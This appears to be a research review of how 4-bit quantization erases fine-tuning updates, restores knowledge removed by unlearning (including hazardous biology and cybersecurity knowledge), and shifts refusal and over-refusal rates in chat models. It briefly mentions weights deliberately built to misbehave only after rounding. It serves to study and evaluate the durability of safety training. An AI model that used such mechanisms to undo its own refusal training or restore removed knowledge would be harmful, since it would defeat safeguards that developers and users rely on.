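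Suppose a block has a scale of 1 and its largest weight is exactly 6. Dividing that weight by 6 gives 1, so the scale stays at 1. If the update raises the weight to 6.001, the result is just above 1 and the rule doubles the scale to 2. The block can now store only 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12, with either sign. Weights of 0.5 and 1.5 were storable before, but each is now exactly halfway between two storable values. Such a weight rounds up if its update is positive and down if its update is negative, however small the update is. For example, 0.501 becomes 1 and 0.499 becomes 0.

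An update far below half a quantization step can therefore move many weights by large amounts, in directions that partly follow the update. In gpt-oss-120B, the update changed the scale of 30.2% of the blocks. When Li and colleagues requantized the model without any update, no scale or code changed.

They then tested the two groups of blocks separately. The unmerged adapter scored 92.6% and the full merge 89.4%. Merging only the blocks whose scale had changed gave 89.6%, while merging only the others gave 74.7%, almost the same as the base model's 74.6%. This is strong evidence that the changed scales carried the effect of training into the merged model.

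The merge reproduces the update poorly. In one group of matrices, the stored change was about 12 times the size of the update. Across the whole model, the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.017. The stored change contains a component in the trained direction and a much larger disturbance that happened to do little harm on these tasks.

These results do not establish that MXFP4 is generally safer than NVFP4. The two NVFP4 models are a small Llama model and a 30B Qwen model, while both MXFP4 models have more than 100 billion weights. The formats also differ in block size, and the researchers did not score all the models in the same way. The comparison between simple rounding and the scale search on gpt-oss-120B is much better controlled, because the model, format and adapter stay the same. Changing only the scales changed the share of the AGNews gain that was kept from 86% to 9%.

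### GPTQ and AWQ

GPTQ and AWQ are widely used post-training quantization methods. Both use sample inputs to decide how to round the weights, but only GPTQ reliably preserved the effects of the training.

GPTQ quantizes each layer so as to preserve its outputs on sample inputs. It rounds a weight matrix one column at a time, adjusting the remaining columns after each step to compensate for the rounding error. If the inputs are correlated, an update too small to change how one weight rounds can carry over to later weights, where these errors add up until a weight crosses the midpoint between two quantization levels and rounds differently. Returning the unadapted base is then no longer the best solution, because its outputs differ from the merged model's.

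On Banking77, GPTQ kept 94% of the Llama model's gain, reaching about 91% accuracy. On AGNews, it raised gpt-oss-120B from 75.6% to 92.1% using the same scales as the search that had erased the training. So the 4-bit format could represent the trained behaviour, and the rounding method had lost it. GPTQ's weights had the largest median reconstruction error of the four methods on that test, about 50 times that of the scale search.

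GPTQ needs suitable sample inputs, which can be a problem in mixture-of-experts models because they send each token to only a few of many sub-networks. On the Spider test, more than half of one group of DeepSeek's expert matrices received too little data for GPTQ's calculation to be fully determined. The merged model's Spider score still did not drop, so the shortage of data weakens the guarantee more than it affects the measured result.

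Before rounding, AWQ enlarges the weights that multiply large inputs, which reduces their relative error, and shrinks the inputs to match. It worked no better than simple rounding in most of the tests. In MXFP4, the 32 weights of a block share a scale, so enlarging some of them can make the rounding coarser for the whole block. AWQ's search often left the weights unchanged, including in 99.85% of the experts for one type of DeepSeek matrix on Banking77. On DeepSeek AGNews, AWQ lost 10.8 points and simple rounding lost 3.6, and Li and colleagues could not explain why.

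### Quantizing weights that are not on-grid

Many developers merge an adapter into the original 16-bit weights and then quantize the result. Li and colleagues expect this to cause the same loss as their naive merge, but they didn't measure it. Their argument holds only if the base weights are already on the quantization grid, and the original weights W generally aren't. Small updates to off-grid weights survive quantization on average, as shown in the previous section.

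Quantizing W alone to NF4 with the QLoRA training settings gives Ŵ. Quantizing W + D the same way should therefore give Ŵ plus scattered jumps that average out to roughly D, which is the trained model with some noise. With the running example's gap of 0.00918 between levels and an update of 0.0004, the noise is about 0.0019 per weight, somewhat less than the typical rounding error of 0.0027. Rounding Ŵ + D to NF4 instead returns Ŵ almost unchanged, which is closer to the trained weights but loses almost all of the training.

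A developer who wants an NF4 model should therefore probably merge into W first, even though Ŵ + D is the more faithful merge in 16 bits. This is a prediction from the rounding arithmetic, not a measured result, and it is less certain if a large part of D cancels E.

The older measurements of QLoRA followed by quantization also used base weights that were mostly off the new grid. In *QA-LoRA*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the first LLaMA models with QLoRA, merged the adapters into the dequantized NF4 weights, and used GPTQ to quantize the result to 4-, 3- or 2-bit integers. Most NF4 values did not fall on the new grid because integer levels are evenly spaced, unlike NF4 levels, and the new blocks held 32 weights instead of 64.

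The table gives their results on MMLU after training on FLAN v2, with five worked examples in each prompt.

| Model | Untuned, 16-bit | QLoRA, merged in 16 bits | Then 4 bits | Then 3 bits | Then 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 34.6 | 44.3 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 25.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 46.3 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 49.3 | 38.9 |
| LLaMA-33B | 58.2 | 60.0 | 59.8 | 58.5 | 46.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.4 | 63.9 | 63.5 | 63.0 | 54.3 |

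At 4 bits, the 7B model lost almost three points and the larger models lost less than half a point. At 3 bits, the 7B model lost about three quarters of its gain. At 2 bits, it scored 25%, the same as random guessing on four-option questions.

Quantization also damages what the model knew before training, so these losses don't all come from the adapter. Comparing the model with and without fine-tuning roughly separates the two effects. On a set of common-sense tests, QLoRA raised the 7B model's 16-bit score from 58.3% to 62.0%. After 4-bit quantization, the untuned model scored 57.0% and the fine-tuned one 59.8%, so the gain from training shrank from 3.7 to 2.8 points. The untuned model lost 1.3 points, more than half of the fine-tuned model's 2.2-point loss. Future studies should include the untuned model as a control, because without it developers can't tell whether a drop in the merged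 model's score comes from damage to the training or to the base model's abilities.

The 4-bit losses are much smaller than those in the naive NVFP4 merge. The on-grid argument predicts this, but GPTQ could also explain it, since GPTQ preserved most of the gain even on an on-grid base. Xu and colleagues didn't test simple rounding, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

### From accuracy to refusal

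Li et al. and Xu et al. measured these losses only on tests of classification, database queries, knowledge or common sense. None of these tests measures refusal, so any conclusion about refusal is an inference from how the rounding works.

If rounding returns the stored weights to the base model's values, we can infer with fair confidence that the base model's refusal behaviour returns too, regardless of what the adapter taught. Most refusals that training added should disappear, and refusals that training removed, including unnecessary ones, should come back. General ability scores may look normal in both cases.

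The effect is harder to predict when only part of the update survives. A model that keeps 15% of an accuracy gain may not keep the same share of the added refusals. The classification tasks may also be unusually tolerant of losing part of the update. For adapters from merge-aware training on the Llama model, Li and colleagues found that the largest of the 32 directions in each layer's update was enough for at least 97% of the gain on all three tasks. Refusal might depend on more of the update, or on parts that rounding affects differently.

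GPTQ's good results may not carry over either. It is designed to preserve outputs on its sample inputs, and the statistics in the *Scale-QLoRA* paper suggest that those samples came from the task being tested. If a developer calibrates on ordinary text instead, the samples will contain few harmful requests, so GPTQ may be less likely to preserve the refusals.

Many base models refuse some harmful requests before the adapter is trained, so a developer could see a requantized model refuse and wrongly conclude that the new training had survived. A refusal test after requantization should include the unadapted base in the same 4-bit format, as well as the unmerged adapter, for comparison.

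## Unlearning that 4-bit quantization undoes

Unlearning is further training that removes chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Developers use it to remove copyrighted books, personal data and dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons. Unlearning is the best-measured case in which rounding undoes a safety-relevant change. Most of the studies train all of a model's weights instead of an adapter, but they use the same sequence that produces model (d), a small change to 16-bit weights followed by rounding to 4 bits.

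### Why unlearning needs small updates

The cleanest way to remove a text from a model would be to retrain the model without it, but this is too expensive for large models. Unlearning methods approximate retraining by using a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains related material it should keep.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training and makes the forget-set text less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a version of DPO that has rejected replies but no preferred ones. For a forget-set text y, its loss is

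−(2/β) log σ( −β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] )

where π_ref is the model before unlearning. Neither method protects other knowledge, so developers usually add a second loss on the retain set. This can be ordinary training on that set, or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on it.

The other safeguard is a low learning rate. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the unlearning benchmark MUSE uses a peak rate of 0.00001, whereas Llama 3 8B was trained at 0.0003. Both safeguards keep the weights close to their original values.

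### Forgotten text returns at 4 bits

Zhang and colleagues were the first to show that quantization can restore forgotten knowledge. They used both parts of MUSE. In News, the model has to forget one set of BBC articles and keep others. In Books, it has to forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what a fan wiki says about them. The researchers applied gradient ascent and NPO to 7B models, each alone and with either of two retain-set losses, then rounded the weights to the nearest 8-bit or 4-bit code.

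The table shows the News scores before and after 4-bit rounding. Recitation measures how closely the model continues passages from the forget set, and the other columns measure how well it answers questions about each set. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Recitation | Forget-set questions | Retain-set questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
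| Retrained without the forget set | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent, training on retain set | 0.0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 34.2 → 47.7 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty on retain set | 14.1 → 33.8 | 27.1 → 50.9 | 23.1 → 45.8 |
| NPO, training on retain set | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 38.6 → 48.2 |
| NPO, penalty on retain set | 16.6 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 53.7 | 33.3 → 48.8 |

In models unlearned with a retain-set loss, rounding to 4 bits raised the average share they kept of the knowledge they should have forgotten from 21% to 83%. Rounding to 8 bits changed the scores little. Models unlearned by gradient ascent without a retain-set loss still scored zero on that knowledge at 4 bits, but only because the unlearning had destroyed them, and they scored zero on the retain set too.

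GPTQ and AWQ did no better than simple rounding, whereas in *Scale-QLoRA* GPTQ preserved most of the gain from training. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the sample inputs usually come from general text such as Wikipedia, not from the forget set. If so, a developer who quantizes a safety-trained model with GPTQ should include prompts that bring out the trained behaviour among the sample inputs.

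*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that unlearned models keep about 13% of the original model's knowledge on News, and about 54% after 4-bit quantization. The baseline scores are identical to those in the 2024 paper, and averaging the four recitation scores in the table and dividing by 58.4 gives exactly 13% and 54%, so these figures are not an independent replication.

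The 54% also understates the recovery. Quantization alone lowers the original model's recitation score from 58.4 to 34.2, so no 4-bit version could be expected to score much higher. The unlearned models recovered 92% of that lower score. The 2024 paper seems to use the quantized original as its baseline, which would explain part of the gap between its 83% and the later 54%.

*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) repeated the experiment, using gradient ascent with training on the retain set. Recitation on News rose from 0 to 24.4 after 4-bit rounding, close to the 25.0 in the earlier study. The retain-set score rose even more, from 0.7 to 49.0.

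### Same rounding cell or sharp minimum?

A rounding cell is the range of values that round to the same code. Zhang and colleagues argue that unlearning moves most weights too little to leave their cells, so 4-bit quantization produces almost the same model with or without unlearning. This also explains the 8-bit results, because 8-bit cells are 16 times narrower.

Wang and colleagues propose that unlearning ends in a sharp minimum, where the forget loss is low but rises steeply nearby. Any displacement of the weights, including rounding, would then bring the knowledge back. In support, they moved an unlearned model's weights in two random directions and found that the forget loss changed much more sharply than the retain loss. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) offers indirect support. In its experiments, smoothing the loss around the solution made forgotten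 knowledge harder to restore through further training.

Mishra and Mehreen directly measured the weight updates from unlearning. The mean change was 0.00003, and 83% of the weights did not change. At 4 bits, more than 99.9% of the weights had the same code before and after unlearning. However, this calculation used one rounding step for a whole matrix or the whole model, which is far coarser than a format with blocks of 64 weights.

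Even a realistic step size would leave nearly all the codes unchanged. If neighbouring levels are 0.00918 apart, as in the running example, an update of 0.00003 changes about one code in 310. But the original weights lie between the levels, so the average change still equals the update. A high overlap between codes therefore doesn't prove that the update is gone.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* by Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) also treats updates smaller than half a 4-bit step as lost, which is correct only for weights that were on the 4-bit grid before the update. In a 1B Llama model, the paper reports that 0.7% to 0.9% of the updates from two full-model methods reached half a step, compared with 5.6% for a method that changes only selected layers.

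Rounding does add noise. In the earlier example of an output with 4,096 inputs, updates of 0.00003 that all line up with their inputs would change the output by 0.12 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the updates line up only a tenth as well, the average change is 0.012, which is smaller than the noise. Rounding also moves the base weights, and a typical NF4 rounding error of 0.0027 is about ninety times the mean update. The unlearning update was fitted to the unrounded weights and may not work on weights this far from them.

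So the sharp-minimum explanation is still possible, but the retain-set scores are evidence against its simple form. Rounding raised these scores by 10 to 23 points in the table, bringing them close to the quantized original model's 48.2. In the *QUAIL* run, a model that had lost almost all the knowledge it was meant to retain recovered it after rounding. If the retain loss is flat around the unlearned weights, as Wang and colleagues found, a random displacement should not improve it this much. A return towards the original model explains both the recovery of unlearned knowledge and the higher retain-set scores.

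The two explanations are also related. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) proves that if unlearning raises the loss on forget-set text by M while moving the weights by at most ρ, the slope of that loss after unlearning is at least M/ρ − Lρ, where L limits how fast the slope can change. A small update with a large effect therefore leaves the loss steep. But the loss may be steep only along the direction of the update, and rounding errors point mostly in other directions, so the proof doesn't show that rounding must bring the knowledge back.

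The scores are better explained by a return to the quantized original model, as the same-cell explanation predicts, but the arithmetic shows that not every update below half a step vanishes. Sharpness may explain why an update that survives on average no longer has its effect. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could quantize the original model, convert it back to 16 bits, and add the unlearning update without rounding again. If the unlearning still works, rounding the update was the problem, but if the knowledge returns, the shift that quantization causes in the base weights is enough to undo the unlearning.

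The remedies don't settle which explanation is right. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate to between 0.00005 and 0.0002 and updated only the parts of the network with the largest forget-set gradients. On Books, this kept recitation at zero after 4-bit rounding for NPO with training on the retain set, compared with 66.0 for the standard version. With gradient ascent, however, the score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2. Wang and colleagues rounded about 0.1% of the weights during training, to make the forget loss flatter, and updated only selected layers. On News, this lowered 4-bit recitation from 33.8 to 22.2 for gradient ascent with a penalty. But training with rounded weights can also push updates across cell boundaries, so this improvement fits both explanations.

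### Low-rank adapters as a remedy

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) propose using LoRA to make the updates larger in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*. They argue that freezing the base and restricting the update to a low rank protect general ability, which allows learning rates of 0.0001 or more. The scale α/r can enlarge the update further, and developers can confine the update to chosen layers. More weights should then cross a cell boundary. For off-grid weights, a larger update is also larger relative to the rounding noise.

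The team trained adapters for Llama-2-7B with ranks from 16 to 128, merged them into the original weights, and rounded the result to 4 bits. The table gives the Books scores before and after rounding. For comparison, rounding lowered the original model's recitation score from 99.7 to 94.8 and its retain-set score from 69.6 to 51.1.

| Method | Recitation, full fine-tuning | Recitation, merged adapter | Retain set, full fine-tuning | Retain set, merged adapter |
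|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, training on retain set | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 68.7 → 53.8 | 61.9 → 53.2 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty on retain set | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 62.1 → 44.1 | 62.2 → 50.3 |
| NPO, training on retain set | 54.6 → 41.2 | 22.7 → 20.3 | 60.1 → 50.2 | 59.7 → 58.1 |
| NPO, penalty on retain set | 51.4 → 38.7 | 16.8 → 17.0 | 60.3 → 48.5 | 41.8 → 42.0 |

Forgetting clearly survived rounding in both the merged adapters and the fully fine-tuned models, so this experiment did not reproduce the failure that LoRA was supposed to fix. LoRA's main advantage here was that rounding usually reduced retained knowledge less. With NPO and training on the retain set, for example, retained knowledge fell by 1.6 points with LoRA and 9.9 with full fine-tuning.

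The News results are weaker. Adapters trained with NPO forgot less than full fine-tuning even before rounding, with a recitation score of 46.4 against 26.9 when training on the retain set. Abitante and colleagues don't report how many codes changed, so their explanation for the benefit is unconfirmed. The results show that a merged low-rank update can survive 4-bit rounding when the base is off-grid, which supports merging into W before requantizing.

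### Adapters trained on an NF4 base

Khan and Sohel used the standard QLoRA setup of rank-16 adapters on an NF4 version of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The task was to make the models forget 400 questions and answers about fictitious authors while retaining 3,600 others. Their main test simulates rounding the adapter's weights to 4 bits while the base stays in NF4, so it applies to developers who compress a separate adapter, not to those who merge it into the base.

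In this test, accuracy on the forget set rose from 2.8% to 26.2% for gradient ascent and from 0.8% to 15.1% for gradient ascent with a retain-set loss. Accuracy on the retain set hardly changed. The paper also calls 8-bit rounding harmless because forget-set accuracy was zero for every method. But some of those methods had failed to unlearn and scored around 60% before rounding, so the 8-bit simulation may have stopped the models from answering.

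Khan and Sohel also merged the adapters, saved the result in bfloat16 and loaded it in NF4. The knowledge did not return, and forget-set accuracy fell from 7.0% to 1.4% for gradient ascent and from 4.3% to 0.3% for the version with a retain-set loss. If they merged into the dequantized base, ordinary rounding should have erased most of a small update and brought accuracy back up. They don't specify which base they used, and they give no retain-set accuracy for this test, so the low scores could also reflect general damage to the model.

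The paper's own remedy includes simulated 4-bit rounding in the training loss. It kept forget-set accuracy at about 4% at every precision, but accuracy on the retain set, which covers what the model was supposed to keep, also fell to 4.5%, compared with 52% for gradient ascent.

### Methods that keep their effect

*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pushes the network's internal representations of the unwanted knowledge away from their original values instead of directly lowering the probability of a text. It updates one matrix in each of a few layers and removes the parts of the gradient that would most disturb how the model handles the retained data.

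The tests include WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Random guessing scores about 25%. The last column shows scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before and after rounding.

| Model | WMDP, original | WMDP, unlearned | WMDP, then 4 bits | MMLU, unlearned → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 51.6 | 28.0 | 27.5 | 57.1 → 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8 | 26.3 | 25.2 | 60.6 → 52.9 |
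| Qwen3-8B | 56.5 | 27.1 | 25.6 | 68.9 → 65.1 |

The hazardous knowledge did not return in any of the three models, and MMLU scores stayed high enough to rule out a general collapse. On MUSE News, recitation fell from 8.7 to 7.9. But Fang and colleagues found some loss of ability at 4 bits, most of all on Books, where the retain-set score fell from 62.0 to 48.0.

Other recent methods give similar results. *RepSelect* (2026) tested NF4 with blocks of 64 on Llama-3.1-8B, and the probability of correct answers to hazardous biology questions recovered by at most 0.1 points. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised recitation on News from 1.1 to 5.8 and the forget-set question score from 19.4 to 28.8, but neither score rose on Books. Whether 4-bit rounding undoes unlearning therefore depends heavily on the method and its settings.

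### How far this carries over to refusal training

Refusal training, like unlearning, usually leaves the harmful knowledge in the weights and changes whether the model uses it. If rounding returns the model to its earlier state, it can give the harmful answers again.

Preference training of all the weights at a low learning rate most closely matches these unlearning experiments, since NPO is derived from DPO. Supervised QLoRA training typically uses an adapter learning rate of 0.0002, within the range Abitante and colleagues searched, so its updates may survive quantization better. Refusal may also be easier to preserve than the removal of many separate facts. If the training teaches one general response to harmful requests, it could change the weights in a more coherent way that stands out more from the rounding noise. These are inferences from the mechanism, and the unlearning scores can't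 be used to predict how far a refusal rate would fall.

The rise in retained knowledge suggests that developers who see refusals drop could also check general ability when they compare the model with a quantized copy from before refusal training. If rounding has undone the training, any ability lost to the alignment tax should partly return. If refusals and general ability both fall below that copy's level, quantization damage is the more likely cause.

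## How 4-bit quantization changes refusal and over-refusal in chat models

Rounding can change refusal even when there is no adapter update to lose. Quantizing a finished chat model without further training changes its weights from W to Ŵ, and the quantization error E may alter how the model responds to harmful requests. A chat model loaded in 4 bits for QLoRA may therefore refuse differently from the original before adapter training starts, and every requantization after a merge adds another quantization error.

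As in the comparison of the two merges, a small error changes ℓ, the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a harmful reply, by about Σ gᵢEᵢ, where gᵢ is now the gradient of ℓ in the original model. An ordinary quantizer takes no account of refusals, so the sum can be positive or negative. (Someone can also construct weights deliberately so that they misbehave only after rounding, but the studies below concern ordinary quantization.)

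Developers rarely check whether quantization changes a model's refusal behaviour. Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that they usually run the safety evaluation on the full-precision model and assume the result also holds for the compressed version.

### Stable quality with fewer refusals

Some developers test a quantized model's general quality first and check safety only if quality has dropped. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined whether this shortcut works. The study covers six models with between 1 and about 7 billion weights, in 51 combinations of model and number format. Each model has one baseline, and the other 45 combinations are more heavily quantized builds. Of these, 34 use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. Five use AWQ and six use GPTQ,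 all at 4 bits.

Kadadekar found nine builds in which quality fell by no more than 2 points while the refusal rate fell by at least 10. The quality measure in the table is BERTScore, which compares a model's text with a reference text.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, 3 bits | +1.0 | −13.6 |
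| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, 2 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds are in this group, but none of the 22 GGUF builds with 4 or more bits are. According to a language-model judge, Q4_K_M, the most common 4-bit GGUF format, changed a model's refusal rate by at most 2.7 points. The largest changes were 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after the full set of safety checks and does not recommend any format without testing.

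Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and the correlation for every pair was positive in some models and negative in others. No quality measure would therefore have worked as a general warning of changes in safety.

The losses are too large to be sampling noise, and all nine builds stayed in the same category under a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison between formats is less secure. The 1B Llama model gained more than 8 points of BERTScore from 4-bit quantization, which rounding alone is unlikely to cause. The GGUF builds ran in llama.cpp, the AWQ and GPTQ builds came from other libraries, and each model had only one baseline, so a difference in software or prompt format could account for part of the gap. The result for the 3-bit Llama build also depends on how refusals are counted, because no 3-bit build changed by more than 8.2 points under the judge.

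### Label churn and the 8-bit control

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, ran a smaller but better controlled experiment on three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit format was the default in MLX, Apple's machine-learning library, which rounds each weight to the nearest of sixteen evenly spaced levels, set separately for each group of 64 weights. Kaya set the main tests and decision rules before collecting the relevant data.

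The models responded to harmful requests in two settings. In the first, they continued a compliant reply that had already been started for each of 562 requests. In the second, they answered 400 adversarial prompts from scratch. All replies were generated with greedy decoding and limited to 128 tokens. Another language model judged whether each reply did what the request asked.

Before interpreting the 4-bit results, Kaya measured how much the labels change when the model has not meaningfully changed. Running the same 16-bit weights twice gave identical text every time. An 8-bit version should also behave almost like the original, since it predicts ordinary text equally well. The table shows the results for replies that had already been started. The net shift is the change in the percentage of harmful replies.

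| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies identical to the original's, 8 bits | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| Label churn, 8 bits | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Net shift, 8 bits | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Label churn, 4 bits | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| Net shift, 4 bits | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |

Quantizing to 8 bits changed the wording of most replies and up to a tenth of the labels, but about as many labels changed from complying to refusing as the reverse. Kaya attributes the label changes to replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing, where a tiny difference changes an early token and therefore the rest of the reply. At 4 bits, 18.5% of Llama's labels changed, but its overall refusal rate stayed the same.

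Random sampling changes the labels of replies about as often as 4-bit rounding does. When Kaya drew two sampled replies from the same 16-bit Llama model, their labels differed on 18.9% of the prompts, compared with 19.4% when one reply came from the 16-bit model and the other from the 4-bit model. A single request that the original refuses and the 4-bit version answers is therefore very weak evidence that quantization has damaged refusal. *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the same pattern in ordinary benchmarks, where compressed models change many answers from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right.

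Churn still matters to a user whose request gets a different answer. But finding out whether a build refuses less overall requires testing whether the changes in one direction outnumber those in the other. Kaya used McNemar's test, which ignores prompts with the same label in both builds and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

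4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original, a drop of 10.3 points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0). Only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the 4-bit version complied on 13. The 8-bit version's compliance fell by 1.3 points, which chance could explain. The 4-bit drop was about the same size when replies could run to 384 tokens, and it was 5 points on a different set of harmful requests.

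This might look like an improvement in safety, but the model also refused more harmless requests:

| Harmless requests refused | Original | Change at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, plain requests | 17.2% | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, adversarial style | 9.5% | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, plain requests | 26.0% | −6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, adversarial style | 8.6% | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain requests | 17.6% | +1.2 |
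| Qwen3-4B, adversarial style | 21.0% | −8.6 |

The adversarial-style requests are harmless but worded like attempts to get around a refusal. Llama's over-refusal rose only on these requests, so 4-bit rounding seems to have made it more likely to refuse that style without making it better at recognizing harm. Kaya didn't plan this comparison in advance or correct it for multiple testing. Of the 210 prompts, Llama refused 17 that it had answered before quantization and answered 5 that it had refused, a net rise of 5.7 points.

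Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction, but only when the start of its reply was supplied. In those cases, the rate at which it continued into harmful content rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which version had written which, and found an increase of 19.4 points, with a wide interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from the 128-token limit, which 85% of the 4-bit replies reached. When a reply was cut off just after it began to comply, Kaya tended to count it as harmful and the judge did not. The direction of the change is well supported, but its size is uncertain.

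Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either setting.

A general loss of ability does not explain either result. Kaya measured how well each build predicted the original model's replies to harmless prompts. Of the three models, Llama lost the least predictive ability at 4 bits but had the largest shift on adversarial prompts. MXFP4 worsened prediction more than any other working format, yet Qwen2.5-3B in MXFP4 continued harmful replies no more often than the original. Kaya did not run a capability benchmark, which might have given a different ordering.

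### Is it the size of the error or its pattern?

Any change to billions of weights might disturb refusal. Whatever the change, a model with fragile refusals could become more compliant, and a cautious model could become more cautious. The direction of the shift would then depend on the model and hardly at all on the details of the rounding.

To test this, Kaya built 16-bit models with artificial errors in the two cases that had shown a shift. Each started from the original weights and added a different error:

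- **Real error, W + E.** This repeats the 4-bit model in 16-bit storage and checks that the method works.
- **Mirrored error, W − E.** Every weight moves by the same amount as under rounding, but in the opposite direction.
- **Shuffled errors.** The 64 errors in each quantization group stay in the group but go to different weights.
- **Gaussian errors.** Random noise replaces E. Each row of a matrix receives as much noise, measured by its root-mean-square size, as it had rounding error.
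- **Scaled errors, W + ½E and W + 2E.** The pattern stays the same and only the size changes.

The results are percentage-point changes from the original model. They measure harmful continuations of partly written replies for Qwen2.5-3B and compliance with adversarial prompts for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Error added to W | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| The 4-bit model itself | +6.2 | −10.3 |
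| Real | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The gradient formula at the start of this section predicts most of this pattern. Replacing E with −E reverses the sign of Σ gᵢEᵢ, and doubling E doubles the sum. Errors with random signs give a different sum each time, and these sums average to zero. In Kaya's data, the six random versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, and neither average differed clearly from zero. The shift was roughly proportional to the scale of the real error, at 4.6 points per unit for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 for Llama-3.2-3B.

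The size of an error does not determine its effect, since shuffled, Gaussian and mirrored versions of the same size did not all move each model in the same direction as the real error. Even at half size, the error in Llama made the model 5.8 points less compliant, while changing its loss on ordinary text by only 0.005 nats per token. A developer who checks only perplexity would probably miss the drop in compliance.

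The evidence is less clear for Llama than for Qwen. Llama's shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points, almost half of the real shift, and Kaya estimates that up to a third of the shift does not change sign with the error. Part of the shift may therefore come from a tendency of the model. The mirrored results are also weak on their own, since both intervals include or touch zero, but the difference between the effects of the real and mirrored errors is clear in both models.

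Kaya's conclusion that the shifts are specific to the rounding error also doesn't mean that rounding is more harmful than random noise of the same size. One of Llama's Gaussian versions became 6.5 points more compliant. The six random results for Llama have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the result with the real rounding error is a little under two standard deviations from their average. For Qwen, the difference is nearly three standard deviations. Kaya also chose these two cases because they had shown a shift, so the effects of rounding were likely to look large beside those of new random errors. The data fit just as well with a simpler explanation, that every error of this size shifts refusal in a direction that depends on the error's details, and a 4-bit model contains one such error.

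### Other quantizers at the same precision

If the details of the error decide the direction, then two 4-bit versions of one model can behave differently. Kaya found this too.

| Format | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLX default, 4 bits | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | – | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| GGUF, Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The GPTQ conversion of Qwen2.5-3B produced an unusable model. Q4_K_M did not shift either model significantly, although it changed 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's. Q4_K_M stores 5 bits per weight including the scales, compared with 4.5 for the MLX default. The extra half bit doesn't explain the result for Qwen, because an MLX version with groups of 32 also uses 5 bits and still raised Qwen's harmful continuations by 4.1 points.

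Kaya also found that in Llama, the quantization errors from MXFP4 and the default format are almost unrelated, with a median cosine similarity of 0.07, but both formats made the model less compliant. This is hard to explain if only the exact pattern of errors matters, and it adds to the signs that Llama tends to refuse more when its weights are disturbed.

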